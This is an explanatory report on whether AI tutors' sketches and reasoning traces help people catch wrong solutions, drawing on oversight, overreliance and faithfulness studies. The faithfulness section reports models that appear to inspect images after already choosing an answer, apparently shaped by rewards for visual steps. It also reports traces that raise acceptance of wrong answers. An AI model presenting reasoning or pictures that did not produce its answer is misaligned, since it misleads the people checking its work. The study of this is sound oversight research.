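# Visual Sketching in AI Tutoring: Does It Help People Catch Wrong Solutions or Make Them More Convincing?

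## What would it mean for a drawing to improve oversight?

An AI tutor is a program, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, that explains a subject to a learner and works through problems step by step. Early AI tutors explained almost everything in text and formulas. Many now also sketch the triangle in a geometry problem, plot a curve, or animate a gas as its pressure rises. In March 2026, OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* announced interactive graphics for more than 70 math and science topics. At the time, 140 million people a week were already using ChatGPT for help with those subjects. Google's Gemini had gained interactive diagrams the year before, according to dig.watch's *ChatGPT dynamic visual explanations introduce interactive learning tools*. Researchers have also built tutors that draw, such as Interactive Sketchpad, which adds diagrams to its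 explanations.

AI tutors sometimes produce wrong solutions, and these can be as fluently written and neatly drawn as correct ones. Oversight here means that a person examines an AI's output and can reject it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, call oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks the system would otherwise bring. By that standard, a drawing improves oversight if people who see it accept fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones.

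No known experiment directly tests whether an AI tutor's sketches improve oversight. The evidence comes from related tasks, and how well it applies to AI tutoring depends a good deal on who was checking and what they were looking at.

### Who does the checking

The person checking a solution may be a student doing homework, a teacher previewing a lesson, or an evaluator paid by a developer to grade a model's answers. In medical research, it is often a clinician. Teachers and evaluators can usually solve the problem themselves if they take the time. Students often can't, and the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake is frequently what the lesson is supposed to teach.

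Learners can still catch some errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) contrasts an invented reference, which a student can look up, with flawed reasoning, which takes expertise to spot and so tends to go unnoticed. Novices lack both the subject knowledge and the skill of judging their own understanding. They also have more to lose than an evaluator, because a student who misses an error may learn a faulty method and use it again, while an evaluator has misgraded one answer.

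### Help now, or understanding later

Suppose an AI tutor is working out how high a 5-metre ladder reaches up a wall when its foot is 3 metres from the base. The tutor adds the squares where it should subtract them, gets 34, takes the root and answers 5.8 metres. A student who reads only the algebra may accept this, but one who also sees the triangle, drawn to scale from the wording of the problem, may notice that the ladder can't reach higher than its own length.

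One claim is that a picture on the screen makes a flaw easier to see during checking. Another is that weeks of lessons with good drawings give students a firmer grasp of right triangles, so that they later catch such mistakes even without a drawing. The first is an effect *with* a technology and the second is an effect *of* it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they design a test of how well people work with an AI assistant and measure a person's own understanding with the AI switched off.

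The two claims need different experiments. To test whether drawings help people check a solution, researchers would show people the same solutions with and without the drawing and count the errors caught. To test whether drawings improve lasting understanding, they would teach one group with drawings and another without, then have both groups check new solutions without drawings. A good result on one test would not guarantee a good result on the other. For example, a diagram could make the ladder mistake obvious without making the student any better at checking the next problem.

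### What counts as a visual aid

The things that designers put next to an AI's answer have little in common apart from being visual.

| Visual aid | What it shows | What a checker can compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture of the problem | The objects and quantities in the question, such as the ladder and the wall | The wording of the question |
| Graph of the steps | Each step as a box, with arrows to the steps that depend on it | The written solution, step by step |
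| Highlighting | Selected words or lines, in colour | The parts left uncoloured |
| Heat map (saliency map) | The regions of an image said to have influenced the model's output | The checker's own view of which regions matter |
| Data chart | Numbers as bars, points or curves | The underlying figures |
| Animation | How something changes over time | Earlier frames, if the checker can stop and go back |

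A sketch of a geometry problem shows the objects in the problem, such as a ladder, while a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's answer. If heat maps lead doctors to accept wrong readings of X-rays, that is a reason to be cautious about heat maps but only weak evidence about geometry sketches. Highlighting differs from both because it adds no information and only directs attention.

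*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether a cue to a problem is accessible to the overseer, whether the overseer notices it, and how the overseer interprets it. We can use these distinctions to ask what each aid does. The scale drawing of the ladder makes accessible a cue that was hidden in the algebra. Highlighting can help a checker notice a cue that was already there, or draw attention away from it. A polished finish may change the checker's interpretation by making the work look careful, even if it adds no cue.

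### Measuring whether people catch errors

Two proportions describe how well a checker judges a set of correct and wrong solutions. The *error detection rate*, H, is the share of wrong solutions that the checker marks as wrong. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of correct solutions that the checker marks as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker who marks every solution as wrong has a perfect error detection rate, and one who marks none as wrong has a perfect false alarm rate.

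Signal detection theory converts the pair into two more informative quantities, sensitivity and a cutoff. It assumes that every solution raises some degree of suspicion in the checker, and that suspicion follows one bell curve for correct solutions and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The cutoff is the level of suspicion above which the checker flags a solution.

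Put the peak for correct solutions at 0 and the cutoff at k. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (z of 0.5 is 0, z of 0.84 is about 1). Subtracting one from the other gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*Response bias*, written c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the peaks, k − d′/2, which comes to

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

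A d′ of zero means that the checker cannot tell wrong from right. A positive c means a leaning towards accepting, a negative c a leaning towards rejecting. (If someone flags all of the wrong solutions or none of the correct ones, z becomes infinite, so researchers usually add half a flag to each count and one solution to each total before they calculate.)

Now suppose that a student checks 100 solutions, 30 of them wrong, under three conditions. The numbers are invented.

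| Condition | Wrong ones flagged (of 30) | Correct ones flagged (of 70) | Right judgements | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drawing | 18 | 14 | 74 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Persuasive drawing | 12 | 7 | 75 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Informative drawing | 24 | 7 | 87 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Without a drawing, H is 0.6 and F is 0.2, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10. The persuasive drawing makes the student more willing to accept any solution, right or wrong. False alarms fall from 14 to 7 and missed errors rise from 12 to 18, so overall accuracy rises by a point even though the student misses 50% more errors. The drawing changes the student's bias but hardly changes sensitivity, since the 0.07 difference in d′ is well within its standard error of about 0.3 with this few solutions. With the informative drawing, the student catches 24 of the 30 errors and also raises fewer false alarms than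 without a drawing.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of oversight because most of the solutions are correct, and it becomes more misleading as tutors improve. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a reader who accepts every answer scores 90%. Their measure therefore gives wrong and correct answers equal weight.

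### When accuracy hides the change

An experiment with real people produced a result close to the persuasive row, though it used text instead of drawings. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, and another had only an AI-written explanation of each answer. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article and 80.8% with the explanation, and it did not differ significantly across the study's groups. Acceptance did differ significantly, with people accepting 71.5% of answers when they had the article and 86.5% when they had the explanation.

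Those averages imply that people flagged roughly 74% of the wrong answers when they had the article and roughly 40% when they had the explanation. They also give a d′ of about 2.0 with the article and 1.8 with the explanation, and a c of about 0.3 and 1.2, though calculating these from group averages is only approximate. The two groups were about equally able to tell wrong answers from right ones, but the readers of the explanation accepted many more answers.

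Two kinds of explanation can also lead to equal accuracy but different rates of accepting wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested high-school graduates on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each problem came with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate steps it had produced before answering. Others saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly, but the trace readers accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 46.9% for the other group.

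Palod and colleagues conclude that the traces were persuasive and not informative, but their figures suggest that the traces did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw only the bare answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.16. Trace readers accepted 75.0% of the correct answers, and their d′ was about 0.57, slightly above the 0.54 for the two-sided arguments. They still caught no more errors, because they had also become more willing to accept answers. With 25 people in each group, none of these estimates is precise.

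Expertise may not protect against this shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, some of them with an AI's recommendation. The recommendation led people to require less evidence before saying yes, but did not significantly change their accuracy. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their bias. If this holds for tutoring, a teacher would catch more errors than a student but, like the students, could still become more willing to accept a solution.

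Extra material can also make checkers flag correct work as wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI models as the checkers and varied how detailed an account of the work came with each recommendation. Detection stayed near 100%, but in the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. AI checkers are a poor guide to how students behave, but the result is a reason to always report false alarms, because a drawing that made students suspicious of everything would look successful if only the errors caught were counted.

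### Overreliance, trust and a pleasing picture

Researchers call accepting a wrong answer *overreliance*. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behavior, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A person can rely on a system without trusting it much, for instance to save time. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice, a definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) takes from earlier work. In the terms above, the overreliance rate is 1 − H and the under-reliance rate is F. The student with the persuasive drawing over-relied on 18 of the 30 wrong solutions, or 60%.

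Questionnaires about trust, helpfulness or clarity cannot provide these numbers. Developers can collect such ratings without showing anyone a wrong solution, and a drawing of the wrong triangle may still be clear. When researchers have measured both how people feel about explanations and whether they detect errors, the results have often disagreed. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from photographs whether meals were high in fat, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI justified its advice with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of similar meals. Most participants preferred the list and trusted it more. When the advice was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the photographs. The photographs also carried different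 information from the list, so the difference can't be attributed to the visual format alone.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch between preference and accuracy among written formats. They planted errors in some otherwise correct solutions and asked 50 people to name the faulty step, a task known as error localisation. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, people found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which slightly fewer people preferred, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions.

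In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants judged the AI's answers less accurately when they said its reasoning trace had helped them understand how it reached the answer. In those cases, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said the trace had not helped, they judged correctly 66.7% of the time. Part of the reason is that the unhelpful traces mostly accompanied wrong answers, so a confusing trace was a warning. A tidy drawing of the same confused reasoning might remove that warning.

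Most reports from users of drawing tutors so far resemble questionnaire answers. OpenAI says that students in early testing found the interactive graphics helped them see how variables relate, and that parents liked having a more dynamic way to work through problems with their children. These comments are somewhat relevant to whether drawings build understanding, but none of them concerns a wrong explanation.

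## What do AI tutors draw, and does the drawing reflect the model's reasoning?

An AI tutor can draw by writing a short program that plots the picture or by generating the image directly. Lee, Chen and Liang (2025) built a tutor that draws with programs, and *Interactive Sketchpad* describes it in enough detail to follow a drawing from the student's question to the screen.

### How Interactive Sketchpad works

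The tutor runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Lee and colleagues trained the model further on sample conversations in which a tutor mixes hints with pictures. When a student sends a problem, the tutor goes through five steps.

1. GPT-4o decides whether a picture would help. It doesn't need the student's permission to draw one.
2. If a picture would help, the model writes a program in Python, usually with a standard plotting library.
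3. A tool called Code Interpreter runs the program. If the program crashes, the model rewrites it and tries again until it runs.
4. The model writes a short hint that refers to the picture. Its instructions forbid it to give the solution unless the student asks.
5. The picture appears on a shared whiteboard. The student can write on it and send back a screenshot, which the model reads before it gives the next hint.

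Programs draw precisely, but a program that runs without crashing can still draw the wrong picture. Lee and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem in which a circle has its centre at R and passes through S. The program behind the correct drawing set the radius to the distance from R to S. The program behind the incorrect one used a radius of 100 regardless of where the points were. It ran without an error, but the points that belonged on the circle ended up inside it. Lee and colleagues warn that a picture like this may confuse both the student and the model and lead to a wrong answer. They suggest adding a checker that inspects the finished picture.

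A careful student could catch this mistake because the points visibly miss the circle. If the program had drawn a 50-degree angle and labelled it 45, few students would have noticed.

### What seven students thought of it

Seven undergraduates alternated between Interactive Sketchpad and ChatGPT on a set of math problems, then rated Interactive Sketchpad on a five-point scale. On average, they gave the accuracy of its visuals and the intuitiveness of its interface 4.71 each, the clarity of its visuals and the effectiveness of its hints 4.57 each, and its responsiveness 4.43.

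Lee and colleagues conclude that their approach "significantly improves task comprehension, problem-solving accuracy, and student engagement". However, they report no test of learning, no count of problems solved with each system, and no measure of whether students noticed mistakes.

Seven students gave the pictures an average rating of 4.71 out of 5, so they clearly liked them. But students can only rate a picture's accuracy if they know what the correct picture looks like, and Lee and colleagues recruited students who were not experts in all of the topics. One student called the graphs "good sanity-checks for my workings". A graph can only check a student's work if the graph is right, and Lee and colleagues did not examine what students did when one was wrong.

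### A graph that fits two answers

One of the paper's examples asks for the integral of 2 sin x from −π to π. The curve dips below the horizontal axis between −π and 0 and rises above it between 0 and π, which makes two lobes of the same size. An antiderivative of 2 sin x is −2 cos x, so the two halves of the integral are

from −π to 0: (−2 cos 0) − (−2 cos(−π)) = −2 − 2 = −4

from 0 to π: (−2 cos π) − (−2 cos 0) = 2 + 2 = 4

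Each lobe has an area of 4. An integral counts area below the axis as negative, so the total is 0.

Suppose a tutor shows the same graph with both lobes shaded and explains that the integral is the shaded area, 4 + 4 = 8. (This wrong version is invented, not one of the system's outputs.) The curve and shading are correct, but 8 is the total area between the curve and the axis, not the integral. The picture seems to support the wrong answer because the student can see two equal regions and add them up.

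A student who already knows the rule about signs could use this graph to catch the mistake, since the matching lobes make it easy to see that they cancel. The graph doesn't teach the rule, though. Labeling the lobes −4 and +4 would help, but a model that had ignored the sign would be unlikely to do that.

Interactive Sketchpad can also check an integral numerically by writing a program that cuts the region under the curve into thin slices and adds them up. For 2 sin x, the slices below the axis are negative and the sum is 0, which would contradict an answer of 8. But if the model had treated the integral as the total area, it might write the program to count every slice as positive, and the check would then return about 8.

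### Tutors that write and read by hand

Newer tutors use more handwriting. AmIWrite writes by hand on a tablet while it talks the student through a problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AmIWrite*, had 40 people use both this tutor and a text-based one on two linear algebra topics. They wanted to preserve the benefits of one-on-one handwritten teaching where there are too few human tutors. Commercial assistants have moved towards pictures that students can manipulate, such as ChatGPT's interactive graphics and Gemini's interactive diagrams. These can show how quantities relate in general, rather than illustrate one particular solution.

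Some tutors look at the student's drawing instead of making their own. Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, pointed a phone camera at the student's paper so that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could follow the work. They gave 117 adults 35 minutes of calculus practice. In one group the tutor couldn't see the paper, in another it saw the paper whenever the student asked for help, and in the third it could also step in uninvited. Average test scores rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of 9, with no detectable difference between the groups. Every group had a tutor, so the study can't separate the effect of tutoring from that of practice.

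The tutor's messages were usually correct. Three annotators checked a sample of 146 messages that contained a mathematical claim, and each judged about 97% of them correct. Learners received about 19 messages each, so that rate would mean roughly one wrong message for every two learners. The tutor also had a reference solution to every problem, which a student asking about homework usually can't provide.

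### How often do models draw or read a figure wrongly?

There is no general error rate for the drawings that AI tutors make. The closest evidence concerns flowcharts and tree diagrams. Logacheva, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, turn 25 teaching texts into 150 diagrams. They then spent about 100 hours checking the diagrams for false statements, omissions, and content that was not in the text. They counted a diagram as flawed if it contained even one inaccuracy.

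The study compared three ways of asking a model for a diagram. The simplest gave the model instructions and the text. The most successful gave it an analysis of how the parts of the text relate to one another, along with an example of such an analysis turned into a diagram. This method cut the odds of a mismatch with the text by nearly 70%, which is a smaller cut in the share of flawed diagrams. If half had been flawed to begin with, for example, the share would have fallen to about 23%. An AI grader scored another 600 diagrams, some of them by GPT-5.6 models, and the same method again produced more faithful diagrams.

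The more faithful diagrams did not look significantly better. The models had inspected the 150 diagrams and tidied their layout before the human raters saw them, so a student could not have relied on a messy layout as a sign that the content was wrong.

A tutor also needs to read figures, to understand the problem and to respond to what the student has drawn. *Seeing Is Solving* tested this with 376 middle-school math problems that require the accompanying figure. The best of six models answered a little over half of them correctly. When the researchers removed the figure, the models nearly always declined to answer rather than guess, which suggests that they could at least detect when a problem required it.

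*SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on messier drawings, using 1,015 hand-drawn student answers to questions in geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. The models graded each answer with a correct diagram for comparison. GPT-5 did best, judging 78.4% of the answers correctly. Three people without special expertise reached 83.3% on a sample of 160 answers. About 54% of the sketches were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 54%.

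OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, and the newer tutor in the study by Kotalwar and colleagues made few mathematical errors when working from handwriting. Misreading still matters for tutors such as Interactive Sketchpad because they use the student's annotated picture to decide what to draw next. If the tutor misreads a student's triangle, its next diagram may repeat the mistake more neatly.

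### Three ways a drawing can relate to an answer

Two identical drawings can have very different connections to the answers beside them, depending on how the model produced them.

| Type of drawing | How the model or program makes it | What may happen if the solution is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working drawing | The model draws it before answering and uses it to reason | The drawing may contain the cause of the mistake |
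| Illustration | The model draws it afterwards, from its finished solution | The drawing usually repeats the mistake |
| Independent drawing | A program draws it from the facts in the question, without using the solution | The drawing may conflict with the solution |

Visual Sketchpad, which Yushi Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early system for working drawings. It wrote programs that added to a figure, for instance by drawing an extra line in a geometry problem, and then reasoned from the result. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own system, Interactive Sketchpad, on five kinds of problem, setting Interactive Sketchpad to solve the problems outright instead of giving hints. The largest difference was on maximum-flow problems, which involve finding how much can pass through a network. GPT-4o alone solved 25.0% of these, Visual Sketchpad 66.3%, and Interactive Sketchpad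 100%. On deciding whether two networks have the same structure, the scores were 50.8%, 65.3% and 75.0%, in the same order. On the other three tasks, GPT-4o alone scored at least 84%, and Interactive Sketchpad beat Visual Sketchpad by less than two percentage points.

Lee and colleagues attribute Interactive Sketchpad's lead over Visual Sketchpad to calculation. Visual Sketchpad's instructions encouraged the model to reason from pictures, while Interactive Sketchpad could compute the answer with code. So when Interactive Sketchpad shows a student a picture beside a correct answer, the model may not have used the picture to reach that answer.

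The order in which a picture and an answer appear on the screen also doesn't reliably show whether the model used the picture to reach the answer. A model can settle on an answer, draw a picture, and only then write the answer down. A student who sees the picture first might reasonably assume that the answer came from it.

An independent drawing is the most promising kind for catching mistakes, but readers can use it to check only what it shows. The plain graph of 2 sin x is independent because the program needs only the formula in the question to draw it. Readers could use it to catch a solution that put the curve above the axis throughout. They couldn't tell from it that the answer 8 is wrong, because it shows the shape of the curve but doesn't give the value of the integral.

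### Does changing the picture change the answer?

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. To test whether a picture is faithful, researchers change or remove it partway through the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Most of these experiments use *crops*, enlarged pieces of a photograph that a model requests when it needs to see a detail. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large photographs. Introducing mistakes into the models' written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.1 points for DeepEyes and 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the crops with pieces from the wrong part of the photograph lowered accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.6 points, and neither drop was statistically significant.

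This suggests that the models mostly ignored their crops. Another possible explanation is that the written reasoning, which the researchers left unchanged when they swapped the crops, already described what the original crops showed. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided this problem by swapping the crops while the model was still reasoning, so that it wrote the rest of its reasoning after receiving the wrong crop. They tested six models whose code is public. These are the results on the same set of photographs.

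| Model | Accuracy with the requested crops | Accuracy with random crops | Attempts that ran out of crop requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Random crops barely affected accuracy for three of the models but greatly reduced it for the other three. Those three often identified the crop as the wrong part of the photograph and kept requesting another until they reached the limit, in many cases without ever giving an answer. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal, so running out of requests explains only part of the drop.

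Requesting a crop sometimes helped a model even when the crop it received was irrelevant. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the probability of the correct option and that of the most likely wrong one, before and after each crop. For DeepEyes, the requested crop widened this gap by 0.412 on average, and an irrelevant crop widened it by 0.359, so about 87% of the improvement did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the improvement depended on what the crop showed.

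Wang and colleagues also sorted the models' attempts by whether the crops had contributed anything. In about 58% of the attempts where the crops contributed nothing, the model had reached its final answer before requesting a crop. A person reading such an attempt would see the model inspect the photograph and then answer, although the inspection had not affected the answer.

Both groups of researchers suspect that training is responsible. Developers often reward a model for a correct final answer, or for including visual steps, without checking whether the pictures helped. Liu, Pan and colleagues trained a model with an extra reward for crops that contained enough information to answer the question. After this training, wrong crops lowered the model's accuracy by 3.7 points. The effect was small but, unlike the earlier ones, statistically significant.

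### When the model makes the drawing itself

A drawing has more scope to help or mislead than a crop, because it adds something new, while a crop only shows part of a photograph the model already has. In *Model Guides You How to Draw*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied two small models that generate their own pictures while solving math problems. Each time a model drew a picture, the researchers let it continue once with the picture and once without it.

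A model called MathCanvas got the right answer only with the drawing in 27.1% of cases and only without it in 25.5%. The drawings therefore seem to have affected the answers a great deal while doing almost as much harm as good. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because models often give different answers when they attempt a problem twice. The researchers' categories also omit cases where the model was wrong both times, and including those would lower both percentages.

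Gao and colleagues had MathCanvas attempt each problem 16 times. For 40.5% of the problems, drawing helped in at least one attempt and hurt in at least one other. This variation makes it hard for a developer to decide in advance which problems need a picture.

Gao and colleagues also looked at how a bad drawing leads to a wrong answer. In one case, the model redrew a three-by-three grid as a two-by-two pattern with extra shapes. In another, it turned a geometric figure into an irregular shape that didn't close. They found that for 92% of the text the model wrote afterward, it gave more weight to its own distorted drawing than to the original figure. A student who compared the drawing with the original might have caught either mistake.

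Other experiments suggest that models use the pictures they generate. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports that removing an intermediate image or covering it with heavy noise disrupted the later steps more than removing or contradicting the intermediate text did. This shows that the model needed a usable image at that point, but heavy noise is a crude change, so the result doesn't show that the model would have detected one wrong line in a neat drawing.

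In *Beyond Generation and Accuracy*, Dong, Pan and colleagues (2026) separated the value of having a good diagram from the ability to draw one. They collected 600 geometry problems that require an extra line, such as a segment joining two points. Models attempted them with the original figure alone, with a drawing of their own, or with a correct diagram that the researchers supplied. The correct diagrams consistently improved accuracy, but the models' own drawings did not provide the same benefit. The models misread the original figure, drew something other than what they had planned, or drew the new line but didn't use it properly.

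An accurate drawing can also mislead a model. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) compares two models on a circle problem. One described two helpful lines in words, drew nothing, and correctly found a radius of 5. The other drew an unhelpful line, and its calculation failed. Someone checking that picture for errors might find none, because the mistake was the choice of line.

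Whether a drawing reflects the model's reasoning varies by model, with some models ignoring their drawings and others relying on them heavily. These experiments cover mostly small models with public code, and Wang and colleagues say they could not run their tests on closed models such as OpenAI's o3. Nobody has published a comparable test of the drawings in a commercial tutor.

A drawing that reflects the model's reasoning would help a student check the solution even when the drawing is wrong. If the model worked from an incorrect two-by-two grid, for example, the student can see where the mistake began. But a student could confirm that every line of a drawing is correct without learning whether the answer is correct, if the model didn't use the drawing to reach it.

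### Why a copied mistake is hard to catch

In the earlier example of the 5-metre ladder, the tutor added the squares instead of subtracting them and got 5.8 metres. It may have mixed up the sides of the triangle. If it used 5 metres as the height of the wall, then adding the squares would be correct, and 5.8 metres would be the length of the sloping side.

A model that had misread the problem in this way could still draw a triangle to scale, with an upright side of 5, a base of 3 and a sloping side of 5.8. The picture would match the algebra because both came from the same misreading. To find the mistake, the student would have to go back to the question and see that the 5 belongs on the sloping side.

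Agreement between a drawing and a solution is only evidence if the two could have disagreed. Suppose that 30% of a tutor's solutions are wrong. Let a be the chance that the drawing agrees with a wrong solution, and b the chance that it agrees with a correct one. When a student sees that they agree, the chance that the solution is wrong is

0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

Here are the results for three invented cases.

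| How the drawing was made | Agrees with a wrong solution (a) | Agrees with a correct solution (b) | Chance that the solution is wrong when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied from the solution | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Made separately, but from the same reading of the question | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| Made independently from the question | 2% | 90% | 1% |

The copied drawing doesn't change the 30% chance that the solution is wrong, though it may make the solution easier to follow. The independent drawing lowers that chance to about 1%, even though the drawing itself is sometimes wrong.

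The middle row probably describes current tutors best. Interactive Sketchpad uses one model to read the question and write both the plotting program and the hint. Running the program separately prevents slips in arithmetic and plotting, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the model has written into the code. A more independent drawing would need another source for the facts, such as a student who enters the lengths from the question.

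An independent drawing can also conflict with a correct solution. In the last row, the drawing conflicts with 98% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones. These would be the error detection rate and false alarm rate of a student who rejected every solution that didn't match its drawing. The circle with its radius fixed at 100 could cause a false alarm, since the points would miss the circle even if every line of the solution were right.

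## Why can a diagram expose a mistake, and why can it hide one?

A drawing that conflicts with a wrong solution helps only if the student notices the conflict. If the drawing comes straight from the question, the question's words already contain the same conflict, but it can be easier to find in a picture. Larkin and Simon (1987) offered an explanation in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations *informationally equivalent* if a reader could work out everything in each from the other. The two are also *computationally equivalent* if whatever is quick and easy to work out from one is just as quick and easy from the other. A paragraph and a diagram often contain the same information but take very different amounts of work to use.

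Larkin and Simon divide that work into search (locating the relevant facts), recognition (seeing that they fit a rule) and inference (applying the rule). They argue that diagrams mostly reduce the effort of search and recognition.

### Finding the facts that belong together

One of their examples is a puzzle about pulleys. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that passes over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and the second weight also hangs from pulley C. If everything is in balance, how many times heavier is the second weight than the first?

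If the first weight is 1 unit, the rope it hangs from pulls with a force of 1 at both ends. That rope pulls down on both sides of pulley A, so the rope holding pulley A carries 2. This second rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, so pulley C can hold up 4. The second weight hangs from pulley C and from the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

None of these steps is hard, but most readers will have had to go back to the description several times. To measure this kind of searching, Larkin and Simon wrote the puzzle as a list of 25 short statements and worked out how a program would search it for the facts needed at each step. Over seven steps, the program had to examine 138 statements. The last step took 31, because the program had to confirm that no third rope was holding the second weight. Larkin and Simon then grouped the same facts by position, so that looking up a pulley brought up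 everything connected to it. This removed nearly all of the searching, because the facts for each step were in the same place or an adjacent one.

These counts come from a model, not from timing people, and depend on how Larkin and Simon assumed the program would search. They do mention that everyone they watched try the puzzle drew a sketch. Still, the model suggests how a picture could help someone check a solution. Suppose a tutor forgets the first rope and answers 4. In the written puzzle, the fact that this rope helps hold the second weight comes three sentences before the fact that pulley C does too. In a sketch, two lines meet at the second weight, and the tutor's solution accounts for only one of them.

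### Facts that nobody had to add

Recognition matters more in Larkin and Simon's geometry example. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and cross each other between them. One cuts in half the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles this makes are identical in shape and size. The question doesn't list the triangles' corners, sides or angles. Larkin and Simon's program started with 15 facts and took 41 steps to add 78 more, all of which a person would see at once in a drawing. The proof itself then took five steps. Larkin and Simon assume that a person looking at a drawing picks up those 78 facts with almost no effort.

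Barwise and Shimojima (1995) later named this effect a *free ride* in *Surrogate reasoning*, a study of how external aids such as diagrams and physical models take over part of a person's reasoning. In a free ride, someone draws the facts they were given, and a further fact appears in the drawing without any extra step. For example, suppose that all the violinists in an orchestra are vegetarians, and all the vegetarians cycle to work. If you draw a circle for the violinists inside a circle for the vegetarians, and draw that inside a circle for the cyclists, the violinists are also inside the cyclists' circle, even though you didn't set out to draw that.

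The earlier ladder example also gives a free ride. If a student draws a right angle, marks the foot of the ladder 3 metres from the wall and draws a 5-metre ladder to scale, its top touches the wall at 4 metres. The student didn't enter that height; it follows from the other lengths. It contradicts the tutor's answer of 5.8 metres.

A student couldn't add the tutor's answer to the same drawing, because a 5-metre line can't join the foot of the ladder to a point 5.8 metres up the wall. Shimojima, in *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials* (2015), treats this kind of consistency check as a separate strength of diagrams. Three incompatible lengths can't be drawn accurately in one triangle, even though a student could write them down and carry on calculating.

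### When a mistake should show

A mistake should become visible, then, when the drawing is made from the question rather than copied from the solution, and the rules of geometry force it to show something that contradicts the mistake. The contradiction also has to be large enough to see, and the checker has to know what the lines stand for. The following invented examples show how this applies, assuming that the drawing is accurate.

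| Mistake | What the drawing contains | Would a checker see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ladder reaches 5.8 metres | A ladder that touches the wall at 4 metres | Yes, the claimed height is greater than the ladder's length |
| The ladder reaches 4.1 metres | The same | Only by measuring, since at 2 centimetres to the metre the difference is 2 millimetres |
| The second weight weighs 4 | Two lines that meet at the weight | Yes, if the checker compares them with the solution |
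| The integral of 2 sin x from −π to π is 8 | Equal lobes above and below the axis | Only if the checker knows that area below the axis counts as negative |

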